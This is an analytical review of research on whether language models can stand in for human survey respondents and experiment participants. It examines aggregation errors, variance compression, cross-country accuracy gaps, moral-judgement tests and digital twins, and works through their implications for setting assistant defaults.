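An example from Hou and Wang shows how averages can be right while coefficients are wrong. Suppose half of a population goes to church and half opposes some policy (the church and the policy are added here for illustration). If the churchgoers are exactly the people who oppose the policy, the coefficient relating the two is 1. If the simulator instead assigns opposition to a random half, the coefficient is 0. Both sets of data contain 50% churchgoers and 50% opponents, so comparing the totals doesn't reveal the error.

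Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *Structural Consistency of Silicon Samples Generated by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on questions about abortion and unauthorised immigration from the 2020 election survey. Accuracy varied with the level of demographic detail, so a good result for the whole population did not show that the models were accurate for smaller groups within it. The models also gave minority opinions much less often than people did.

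### The Pew study of 2026

All of these results come from models that are now old. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) describes a newer and broader test by Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They used digital twins, which simulate particular people from profiles containing much more than a few demographic labels. The twins answered three recent questionnaires from the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom Pew surveys regularly, and the researchers compared the twins' answers with those of real people.

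Hou and Wang report that simulated response shares differed from the real ones by roughly 12 percentage points on average across nearly 300 questions. A poll of only ten randomly chosen people would have about the same average error on a question that splits the public evenly. Smith concludes that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, and the results varied by AI model.

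Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. The same error can produce both effects. The variance of a set of answers is the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. If two groups of equal size support a policy at 40% and 60%, the variance is 0.24 within groups and 0.01 between them, for a total of 0.25. If a simulator puts support at 10% and 90% instead, overall support is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.09 of it is now within groups and 0.16 between them. Each group has become nearly unanimous, and the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 80.

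Variance compression occurs when simulated answers differ from one another less than real people's do. On a yes-or-no question, the share of people who answer yes determines the total variance, so a simulator that gets this share right can only compress the variation within groups. On a rating scale, the total variance can shrink too. Suchecki and Florès found that personas explained two to three times as much variation in simulated answers as in real ones. This fits a pattern in which the model relies too heavily on the persona's profile and leaves out most of the disagreement among people who share it.

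The Pew Research Center has a stake in whether AI can replace survey respondents. Courtney Kennedy, who is in charge of its survey methods, said in a May 2026 interview that Pew interviews only real people and that replacing them with AI raises ethical and scientific concerns. Hou and Wang also cite a more favourable result for several Pew surveys. A model that predicted answer shares directly was more accurate than the historical average, although it still got the differences between the parties wrong. This is compatible with the less favourable result, since a model can do better than the historical average and still be wrong by 12 points.

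The error also depends on how familiar the question is. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a simulator called THESEUS that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on which party people wanted in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest too, but the pattern is plausible because pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, and language models' training data probably includes many of the results. Most questions about how an AI system should behave are relatively new.

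Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not improve the answers, and some made them worse. Increasing the sample from 500 simulated people to 5,000 only reduced THESEUS's average error from 6.8 points to 6.7.

Using more synthetic respondents can make the conclusions more misleading. In a calculation by Hou and Wang, 45% of people hold an opinion and the simulator gives it 50% of the time. With 100 synthetic respondents, a standard 95% confidence interval contains the true figure in 81% of samples. With 1,000, the interval is much narrower but still centred near 50%, so it contains the true figure in only 11% of samples.

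### Errors that cancel in the average

Simulated survey results are often more accurate for a whole population than for its subgroups. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, report that in Verasight's first test, simulated totals came within four percentage points of the real population figures on frequently asked political questions. The errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

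The THESEUS results have the same pattern. The average error was 6.6 points for the whole sample but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Some of the errors must have cancelled, because if the simulator had erred in the same direction for all three groups, with the right number of people in each, the overall error would have been at least 10.4 points.

Cancelling errors can fool a researcher who does everything right. In the first of two examples from Hou and Wang, a population consists of two groups, and the silicon sample has the wrong number of people in each as well as the wrong answers:

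| | Share of population | Share of silicon sample | Real support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| Group B | 50% | 30% | 70% | 80% |

Real support is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.50, and simulated support is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.52. The totals are close because two errors nearly cancel. The sample has too many people from the less supportive group, which lowers the total by 0.08, and the simulator overstates support in both groups, which raises it by 0.10. Weighting the groups correctly gives 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60. This increases the total error from 0.02 to 0.10 because it corrects the sample but leaves the simulator's overstatement in place.

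The simulator gets the 40-point gap between the groups right throughout this example. In Hou and Wang's second example, the groups are again equal in size, with real support of 30% and 70%, but the simulator puts both at 50%. The overall figure is still correct because the simulator is 20 points too high for one group and 20 points too low for the other. Together, these errors remove the entire 40-point gap between the groups.

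This matters when a developer uses a silicon sample to decide whose values an assistant should reflect. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the assistant should give its own opinion on moral questions when a user asks. The developer sees 50% support in both groups, concludes that the groups agree, and sets one default for everybody. Half of the users will dislike either default. With the real figures, the developer could have set a different default for each group, which would have suited 70% of users.

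Exaggerated differences lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose real support for a setting is 40% in one group and 60% in the other, but simulated support is 10% and 90%. Giving each group its own default would suit 60% of users, not the 90% predicted by the simulation. The other 40% of each group would get a setting they don't want because of a demographic label. The gain over a single default would be 10 percentage points instead of the 40 the developer expected, which may not be enough to justify treating users differently by group.

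A developer could guard against both mistakes by comparing the silicon sample with real people in each group, but this is expensive for small groups, which are often the reason for simulating. Hou and Wang found 27 reports that compared simulated and human results closely enough to include in their review. Of these, 23 compared overall distributions, 19 compared groups, and only five examined how answers relate to one another.

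### Right structure, wrong levels

Psychological theories of values deal mainly with how answers relate to each other. In Shalom Schwartz's circle of ten basic values, tradition and conformity are next to each other, while power and concern for everyone's welfare are on opposite sides. *Teaching Values to Machines* reports that all seven language models tested reproduced the circle.

The researchers told each model to imagine being a person who greatly values one of Schwartz's ten values, which they described in words from his own work. The model then filled in a 40-item questionnaire that describes various people and asks how much each resembles the respondent. The researchers combined the ten versions of each model into a population. The simplest mix gave each value equal weight, while others used human data on how many people have each value as their dominant one. Up to 53% of people have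 no dominant value, and the mix that came closest to the human pattern on average represented them with the model without any value prompt.

To score a population, the researchers calculated how strongly each pair of values was correlated and drew a map on which values that go together are close together. They shifted, rotated and resized this map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch. The models scored between 71 and 88, where 100 is a perfect fit, and larger models did not consistently score higher.

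This score does not measure whether the simulator gets the average rating of each value right. Suppose real people give power an average rating of 2.5 out of 6, but the simulator rates it two points too high for every synthetic respondent, for an average of 4.5. Adding the same number to everyone's rating leaves every correlation unchanged (as long as nobody reaches the top of the scale), so the map and the score stay the same even though the simulated people value power far more than real people do. The method was not designed to predict average ratings, since the researchers chose how many people of each type to include.

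The score may also overstate the models' performance. The prompts describe Schwartz's ten values and the questionnaire measures the same ten, so a model could earn part of its score by matching similar wording. Questionnaires about other things, such as charitable donations, personality and everyday behaviour, are a harder test. For these, the researchers compared how each value was related to each behaviour in the models and in people. With value prompts alone, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns averaged 0.59. When the models instead saw a completed values questionnaire and had to work out the person's values from it, the average fell to about 0.42.

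A simulator that correctly reproduces how values relate to one another could help an assistant guess what else matters to a user who has said that tradition is important. But choosing a default for a whole country requires knowing how many people there consider tradition important.

### Accuracy and equality between countries

Jian and colleagues compared levels in 59 countries. They took human answers from the World Values Survey, divided each country's population into groups by characteristics such as age, gender, education and income, and simulated each group's answers.

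They scored accuracy as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. Large errors can still score close to 1. In Hou and Wang's second example, the simulator reports an even split for a group that actually splits 30 to 70, which would score about 0.97 (using base-2 logarithms). Small differences between countries on this scale can therefore correspond to large differences in percentage points.

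Jian and colleagues were as interested in whether a model simulates different countries equally well as in how accurate it is. Their main index divides the standard deviation of the countries' accuracy scores by their mean, so a lower value means that accuracy varies less between countries relative to the mean. A less accurate model can therefore get a better value. A model that scores 0.80 for every country gets a perfect 0, while one that scores 0.95 for half of them and 0.85 for the rest gets about 0.06, even though it is more accurate for every country. For this reason, the researchers report accuracy alongside the index.

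The models simulated people in wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately, and the inequality was large and systematic. A likely reason is that these countries supply more of the models' training text, although a correlation with national wealth cannot establish this. If a developer sets defaults using a silicon sample of 1,000 people per country, users in poorer countries will get defaults based on a less accurate picture of what they want, even though every country has the same sample size.

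Giving the model additional information in the prompt often improved accuracy and made it more equal across countries. Prompting in a country's own language generally improved accuracy, but the effect depended on the model. Further training on text in a particular language improved accuracy for the countries that speak it, though unevenly. Raising average accuracy did not necessarily make it more equal, since the countries that gained were sometimes not those furthest behind.

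Preference tuning (training on preference feedback) did not systematically improve either accuracy or equality. Models tuned on human choices generally kept more of their accuracy than models tuned on AI choices. These results are a concern for anyone who uses a popular assistant as a simulator, because developers tuned it to give responses that raters like, and the answer a typical rater prefers may poorly predict what a pensioner in Zimbabwe would tell an interviewer.

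Hou and Wang cite another comparison, across 74 countries, in which simulated and human results agreed on 78% of the associations between preferences and demographic characteristics but on only 48% of those involving cultural dimensions. A simulator may therefore reproduce demographic differences, such as those between older and younger people, much more reliably than differences between cultures.

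### Real survey answers and invented personas

General preference tuning did not make models better at representing countries, but tuning on data about a particular country might. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PLURAL*, using about 500,000 synthetic preferences based on real survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries.

The study used questions from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. It kept those about how people ought to live and left out those about personal habits or the state of the world. A language model received a respondent's profile and answers to a group of related questions. It then wrote a realistic request for advice, a reply the respondent would prefer and one they would like less. In one example, a worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions. The preferred reply advises against joining, and the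 other argues for it.

Converting survey answers into synthetic preferences can lose information, so the researchers checked how much was kept. A simple program correctly identified which of five countries respondents came from 89% of the time using their survey answers and 78% of the time using the synthetic preferences, compared with 20% for guessing. The variety within each country also stayed close to that in the survey answers.

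Their most useful test for this question compared real survey answers with invented personas. For India, they generated preferences in the same way from PersonaHub, a large collection of such personas, and trained copies of a small Llama model on 5,000 examples from each source. They then measured how far each copy's advice was from India's scores on nine cultural dimensions, such as respect for hierarchy and planning for the future, on a scale from 1 to 7. The original model's average error was 1.30 points. Training on invented personas reduced it by 7.0%, to 1.21, and training on real survey answers reduced it by 18.1%, to 1.07. Using all of the Indian examples, about 18,000, reduced it to 0.94.

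The comparison covers one country and one model, and another AI model scored the advice. The researchers selected the invented personas by searching for the text "india", which also occurs in "Indiana", whereas the survey respondents were a representative sample of Indians. Some of the survey data's advantage may therefore come from the mix of people rather than their actual answers. Still, the language model that wrote the examples could draw on everything it had learned about India in both cases, and the examples based on real Indians' answers gave considerably better results.

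Human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of replies without knowing which model had written each one. In 66% of comparisons, they judged the reply from the model trained on their country's data to be more typical of the country's values than the original model's reply. The preference was clear in India and Japan but not statistically significant in Brazil. These results probably overstate the difference in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions on which the two models' scores differed most.

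Even with good data, training preserved only a small part of the differences between countries. The real profiles of the five countries differed from one another by 0.49 points on average, but the five trained models differed by only 0.09, or 18% as much. Training the model to imitate the preferred replies, instead of to favour them over the alternatives, preserved up to 30% of the differences. Each model had moved towards its own country, so a developer who looked only at the improvement for each country would miss how alike the models remained.

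A more accurate model would not settle whose values an assistant should reflect. Some respondents thought that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to a job than women. Agarwal and colleagues kept these views in the data because people hold them, but left open whether an assistant should act on them. An assistant that follows its users' national average may also stereotype them. Agarwal and colleagues asked the evaluators both which reply was more typical of their country and which was closer to their own values, but reported only the answers about the country. The two answers can differ. One evaluator in Japan said that Japanese society values harmony and unity, but that individual expression and diversity mattered more to them personally.

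## Simulated participants compared with people in experiments on choice and moral judgement

Unlike a survey, which measures what people think, an experiment measures how a specific change affects their answers. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, treat the groups differently in one respect, and compare their average answers. The difference between the averages is the treatment effect, and a simulator has to reproduce it to stand in for participants.

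A simulator can accurately predict what share of people will choose an option but not how much an experimental change will shift that share, or the reverse. Suppose that 70% of real users prefer the cautious medical reply, and that a label saying a doctor has reviewed it raises this to 74%, an effect of 4 points. A simulator that predicts 55% and 59% is 15 points too low both times but gets the effect right, because the errors cancel when one share is subtracted from the other. A simulator that predicts 71% both times is at most 3 points out but misses the effect. The 12-point average error that Pew found in simulated surveys therefore doesn't show whether language models can predict experimental results.

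### Two large sets of replications

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes selective reporting harder. GPT-4 answered as members of such a sample under each treatment, and the team used the differences between the average answers as the simulated effects. These had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and GPT-4's predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

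The version published in *Nature* in 2026 has the same correlation for its main set of experiments, as Hou and Wang report. The correlation was only 0.39 in a second set, made up of megastudies, which each compare many treatments aimed at the same outcome, such as 20 messages meant to increase vaccination. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line prediction accounts for 72% of the variation in real effects in the main set and 15% in the megastudies. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which argues in favour of such simulations, reports that correlations were also low for field experiments and for differences in a treatment's effect between demographic groups.

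Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) used three models, including GPT-4, to simulate 156 experiments from psychology and management in which participants read a short scenario and say how they would react. According to Hou and Wang, the models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions. An interaction is a difference between two effects. If the doctor's label raises the share by 6 points among older users and 2 among younger ones, the interaction is 4 points. Calculating an interaction takes four averages, compared with two for a main effect, so more errors may not cancel out.

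Hullman and colleagues also point out that, depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not statistically significant in the human samples became significant in the simulated ones. If a simulator gives significant results for 81% of treatments that work and 83% of those that don't, a researcher who simulates 50 of each will get about 40 significant results from the first group and 41 from the second. The researcher could therefore learn almost nothing from a significant result about whether a treatment works. This calculation is pessimistic because the two percentages are the highest reported and may come from different models, and because some of the human null results were probably real effects that the original samples were too small to detect.

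Accuracy also depends on the subject matter. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers with 78% accuracy. Their method did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, the topics closest to what alignment researchers want to know.

### Right order, wrong size

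In a November 2026 reanalysis, Hou and Wang compared the size of each effect estimated by GPT-4 with the size of the human effect, ignoring direction. GPT-4's estimate was larger in 68.4% of cases in the scenario experiments and 52.9% in the text-based survey experiments. The 95% interval for the survey experiments is 44.7% to 61.0%, so GPT-4 may have understated effects there as often as it exaggerated them.

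For the main set of survey experiments, Hou and Wang report a calibration slope of 0.56, which means that when one predicted effect was 10 points larger than another, the real effect was on average only 5.6 points larger. A simulator with such a slope can still overestimate and underestimate effects about equally often, if its largest predictions are much too large and its small ones fall on either side of the truth. Hou and Wang's median gaps within each survey experiment are consistent with this, as the middle half of them ran from 1.04 percentage points too small to 2.51 too large.

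The scenario experiments may show more exaggeration partly because their archive records effects as correlations, which depend on how much the answers vary as well as on the gap between averages. Suppose a change to the story moves the average rating by half a point, both for people and for the simulator. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and simulated ratings one of 0.75, the correlation between treatment and rating is 0.16 for people and 0.32 for the simulator. Variance compression can therefore double an effect that was correct in raw points. It also makes null effects more likely to become significant. Hou and Wang caution that the two archives differ in tasks, scales and methods of measurement, so their data cannot show which of these explains the difference in exaggeration.

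A simulator that ranks effects well but gets their size wrong can still help with screening. A developer with 20 possible warnings about medical advice could simulate all of them and test the five with the largest simulated effects on real users. Even if the simulator doubled every effect, it would pick the same five. But choosing among 20 versions of a warning is much like a megastudy, where the correlation fell to 0.39, so this screening would probably discard some good candidates. Experts who forecast the megastudies' results did about as well as the model, so simulation is a reasonable substitute for expert forecasts, though a poor substitute for running the study.

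The developer needs to know the size of the effect to plan the human study or decide whether a warning is worth using. Suppose the developer recruits enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting the simulated effect. If the real effect is 56% as large, the chance falls to about 35%, and getting back to 80% would take about 3.2 times as many people. The developer might then drop a warning that works. If the developer instead skipped the human study and reported the simulated effect as an estimate, the report would overstate how much the warning protects users.

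### Signs of training leakage

A simulator can also do well because its training data included the experiments or their published results. This training leakage would make its past accuracy a poor guide to its accuracy on new experiments. It also undermines statistical methods that use human answers to correct simulated ones.

Researchers can check for leakage by testing the simulator on results that were still unpublished when its training ended. Hewitt and colleagues did this for some of their studies, and the correlation was about as high as for the rest, so memorised results cannot explain most of GPT-4's success. This is stronger evidence than a high score on famous experiments, such as those that Chen and colleagues took from the economics literature. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 would succeed on new kinds of questions, because an unpublished experiment on political messages can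 closely resemble dozens of published ones.

Other results do depend on the information available to the model. Hou and Wang cite a study of how information changes people's inflation expectations, in which a model's success varied with the historical cut-off date and the information in the prompt.

Another way is to change the materials so that a remembered answer no longer fits. The clearest example comes from research on moral judgement.

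### Moral judgements and small changes of wording

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios, ranging from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95. Many readers took this as a sign that language models could replace human participants, at least in studies that use short, structured scenarios.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, rewrote 30 of these scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the rewritten versions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both versions. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

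| Act | People: original → rewritten | GPT-4o-mini: original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |

The change about prisoners reversed people's judgement but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's. In the traps example, GPT-4o-mini's rating shifted by 2.37 points, compared with 4.02 for people, but it still rated killing rats as unethical. Across all 30 scenarios, average ratings shifted by 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. With the original wording, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. With the new wording, the correlations ranged from 0.46 for GPT-3.5 to 0.64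 for Llama.

Even the near-perfect match on the original scenarios is weak evidence, because almost any sensible rater would have achieved it. People found all 30 acts clearly good or clearly bad, with average ratings either above 2.3 or below −1.9. A program that gave every good act +4 and every bad act −4 would correlate at 0.99 with those averages, even though its ratings would be too extreme and would not show which good acts people admire most. The same pattern may partly explain the 2023 result, although its scenarios were more varied.

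Schröder and colleagues attribute the failure to language models learning to respond similarly to similar text, when two sentences can share nearly all their words but differ completely in meaning. The results only partly support this explanation, because Llama and Centaur often did respond to the change in meaning, though not as people did. The test was also deliberately hard. Some of the new scenarios are bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed widely about many of them. Their ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners averaged −1.35, but with a standard deviation of 2.93 points, so many people approved of it. A model could also have taken "shave" for a misprint of "shame", although the instructions to both people and models stated that strange wording was not a mistake.

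These results show that a model can agree with people on a standard set of scenarios while ignoring the features that people's judgements depend on. This matters for an alignment team that uses simulated moral judgements, because most of the situations an assistant encounters have never been described in a psychology study. The general models tested here date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show that a newer model would fail.

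### Similar judgements, different motives

Rewording a scenario tests whether a simulator reacts to the right features of an act. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) tested whether models also judge the person who acts as people do. In their scenario, a doctor learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Earlier researchers had asked people to judge the doctor's moral character and motives. One group of 125 read about the events as something that had just happened in their own team, and another group of 742 read about them as something they had heard of later. Wu and Dreher gave both versions to five models, using 200 personas for each combination of version and choice, matched to the human samples in age, gender and student status.

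The models mostly ranked the doctor's character as people did, with the silent doctor lowest, but they explained the doctor's behaviour differently. The table gives the change in the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 6, when the doctor reports the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the group of 125.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
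|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People thought that a doctor who reported fraud was acting from duty but was no keener to help others than a doctor who kept quiet. They also suspected the whistleblower of more hostility towards colleagues. All five models rated the whistleblower as much keener to help, and three rated the whistleblower as less hostile. Rescaling the ratings would not fix this, because the models associate reporting fraud with different motives than people do.

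People who thought the doctor wanted to harm a colleague judged the doctor's character more harshly. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, and in the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference fell just short of significance. The ratings of motive and character came from the same answer, so they don't show that either people or models worked out a motive first and then judged the character.

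Some of the apparent agreement on character is also weakly supported. In the first version of the story, the correlations between human and simulated averages were 0.90 to 0.95, but each was based on only four pairs of averages. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though its character ratings barely differed on the story's central contrast, between a doctor who stayed silent (4.09) and one who went to a newspaper (4.08).

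A developer might use simulated judgements like these to train an assistant that advises employees. If an employee asked whether to report a manager's fraud, the assistant's recommendation to report it would be sound, because both the simulated and the real public approve of reporting. But the assistant might not warn that colleagues could suspect a grudge, because the simulated colleagues rarely suspected one.

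### Money, risk and patience

Economists were among the first to propose experiments on simulated people. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) called the language model *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. A researcher can give *Homo silicus* money, information and preferences and observe what it chooses. Horton and colleagues repeated several well-known experiments, including ones on fairness and on people's attachment to the status quo, and got results qualitatively similar to the originals. Qualitatively similar results can still differ in the size of the effect. Classic experiments are also the ones most likely to be in the training data.

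Later tests looked at the whole distribution of choices. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) used a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, and one who expects 19 should ask for 18, so a request indicates how many steps of reasoning the player has taken. Nearly all the methods tested, including advanced ones, failed to reproduce the human distribution of requests across many models. The causes of failure were varied and unpredictable, and included the language of the prompt.

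The widest test of economic preferences covers 74 countries and uses the Global Preference Survey, which measures six preferences, including willingness to take risks and patience. Respondents choose, for example, between a certain payment and a coin toss for a larger one, or between money today and more money in a year. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* describes a simulated version in which eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, answered in place of about 70,000 of the original respondents. Each prompt was in the local language, listed one respondent's characteristics and used amounts of money suited to the country.

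Agreement was modest for individuals and worse for countries, even though averaging over a thousand people should remove noise. This happened because the models had mainly captured how preferences vary with age, gender and cognitive ability. Suppose younger people take more risks than older people in two countries, and one country is more cautious overall. A simulator that uses only age will get some individuals right in both countries, but averaging removes the age differences and leaves the error about how cautious each country is. As with the survey answers from 59 countries, the models did better for countries with more economic development and better digital infrastructure, while population size and the number of internet users made no difference.

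A simulated respondent's caution may also come from the model rather than the person being simulated. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models a choice between investments without telling them whose preferences to follow. Every model was averse to risk, but the degree varied with the company that made it. The models ranked investments in a stable order and avoided options that were worse in every respect. But moving an option to another place in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change the strength of its preference between the first two. These effects alter choices mostly when two options are close, which is when a person's attitude to risk matters most.

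Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model to show chosen levels of risk aversion, and it reached them precisely. Similar training could give a simulator the average risk aversion of any human population. A match on that average would then show only that the training had worked. Researchers would need another comparison, such as how choices change when the stakes rise, to learn whether the simulator behaves like those people.

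### Newer models, fine-tuning and richer prompts

Defenders of simulation can fairly reply that many of these failures involve old models or simple prompts, and that newer models have sometimes done much better. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked models to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation between forecasts and real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for a group of 119 human experts.

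The best evidence for a more recent model concerns choices between whole lives. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 3,000 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then chose between the lives in the same pairs. The human results were still unpublished, so the model could not have learned them.

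GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model that always picks the majority's favourite would also do this, so the result is less remarkable than it sounds. To account for this, Abdel Haq and colleagues used a statistical model to separate noise in people's answers, real differences between people, and GPT-5.4's accuracy. They estimated that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

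Abdel Haq and colleagues also compared trade-offs, such as how much income people would give up for another year of life. These are harder to guess than whether people want longer lives or more money. For longevity and hardship at work, the two features that the study could measure precisely enough, GPT-5.4's valuations were within 50% of the human ones. That is good for a model with no access to the answers, but the margin is wide. If people valued an extra year at $10,000, any estimate from $5,000 to $15,000 would fall within it. The comparison covers only Americans' average preferences, and the researchers make no claim about particular individuals.

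Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected data, can also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They tested the models on studies that were not in this data. The predictions of their best model, a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen2.5-14B, were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's. This figure is relative, so it doesn't show how large the remaining error was.

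Such gains may not extend to unfamiliar material. Although Centaur was trained on psychology experiments, its ratings of the rewritten moral scenarios were no closer to people's than those of the Llama model it was built from. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama. A scenario written to differ from the training experiments is a harder test than an unseen experiment that resembles them.

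Adding demographic detail to prompts had little effect in the whistleblower study. The two human samples differed by almost 16 years in average age, but an age difference of that size changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. People who heard about the events second-hand rated the doctor's sense of duty 0.34 points lower than those who read about them first-hand, while the difference in the models was close to zero. The two human groups differed in recruitment as well as in the story they read, so this doesn't prove that people respond to hearing a story second-hand and models don't. But giving the models the right story and demographics was not enough to reproduce the difference between the two human samples.

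## Simulations of particular individuals

A digital twin is a simulation of one real person. Developers could use one to tailor an assistant to its user, and people could use one to represent them in a collective decision.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) present an early version of the fitted assistant in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They describe each user by how that person prioritizes Schwartz's values, pick out the values that bear on a request, and steer the reply towards those. In 1,501 scenarios where values conflict, this worked better than giving the model the user's demographics or whole value profile, although some users gained more than others.

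Both uses need individual fidelity, meaning that each simulation has to match the person it represents. A simulator can match a population exactly and still give the wrong answer for many individuals, so Pew's comparison of population shares doesn't show how often a twin agreed with the person it simulated. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found that only six of 52 papers that used simulated answers compared them with each participant's own answers across several questions.

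*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models capture an individual user's preferences. It pairs replies that are equally good in general but suit that user differently, so knowing what most people like doesn't help a model choose between them.

### Twins built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known twins, which simulate 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and their views on society. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To create each twin, the researchers put the person's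 interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

The twins' answers matched the participants' on 68.85% of the survey questions. The participants themselves repeated their earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which is the source of the claim that the twins were 85% as accurate as people. This calculation, called test-retest normalisation, avoids marking a simulator down for people's own inconsistency.

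In November 2026 the researchers published a revision, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They also removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview or with one another. On the remaining 150 questions:

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Divided by test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
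| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Model with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

A program that knows nothing about the individual already scores 0.75, so a score of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the demographics-only score and the person's own consistency the personal data closed. That is (72.8 − 60.4)/(79.5 − 60.4), or 65%. In the first version, where demographics alone scored 0.71, the interviews closed about half of the gap. The newer result is therefore a much bigger improvement than the rise from 0.85 to 0.92 suggests.

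A simulator's accuracy can also exceed a person's test-retest agreement. Suppose a woman chooses between two medical replies and picks the cautious one 80% of the time, at random. Her answers on two occasions agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a simulator that always picks caution for her is right 80% of the time. Its normalised score is 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68), so a simulator that scores 1 can still have room for improvement.

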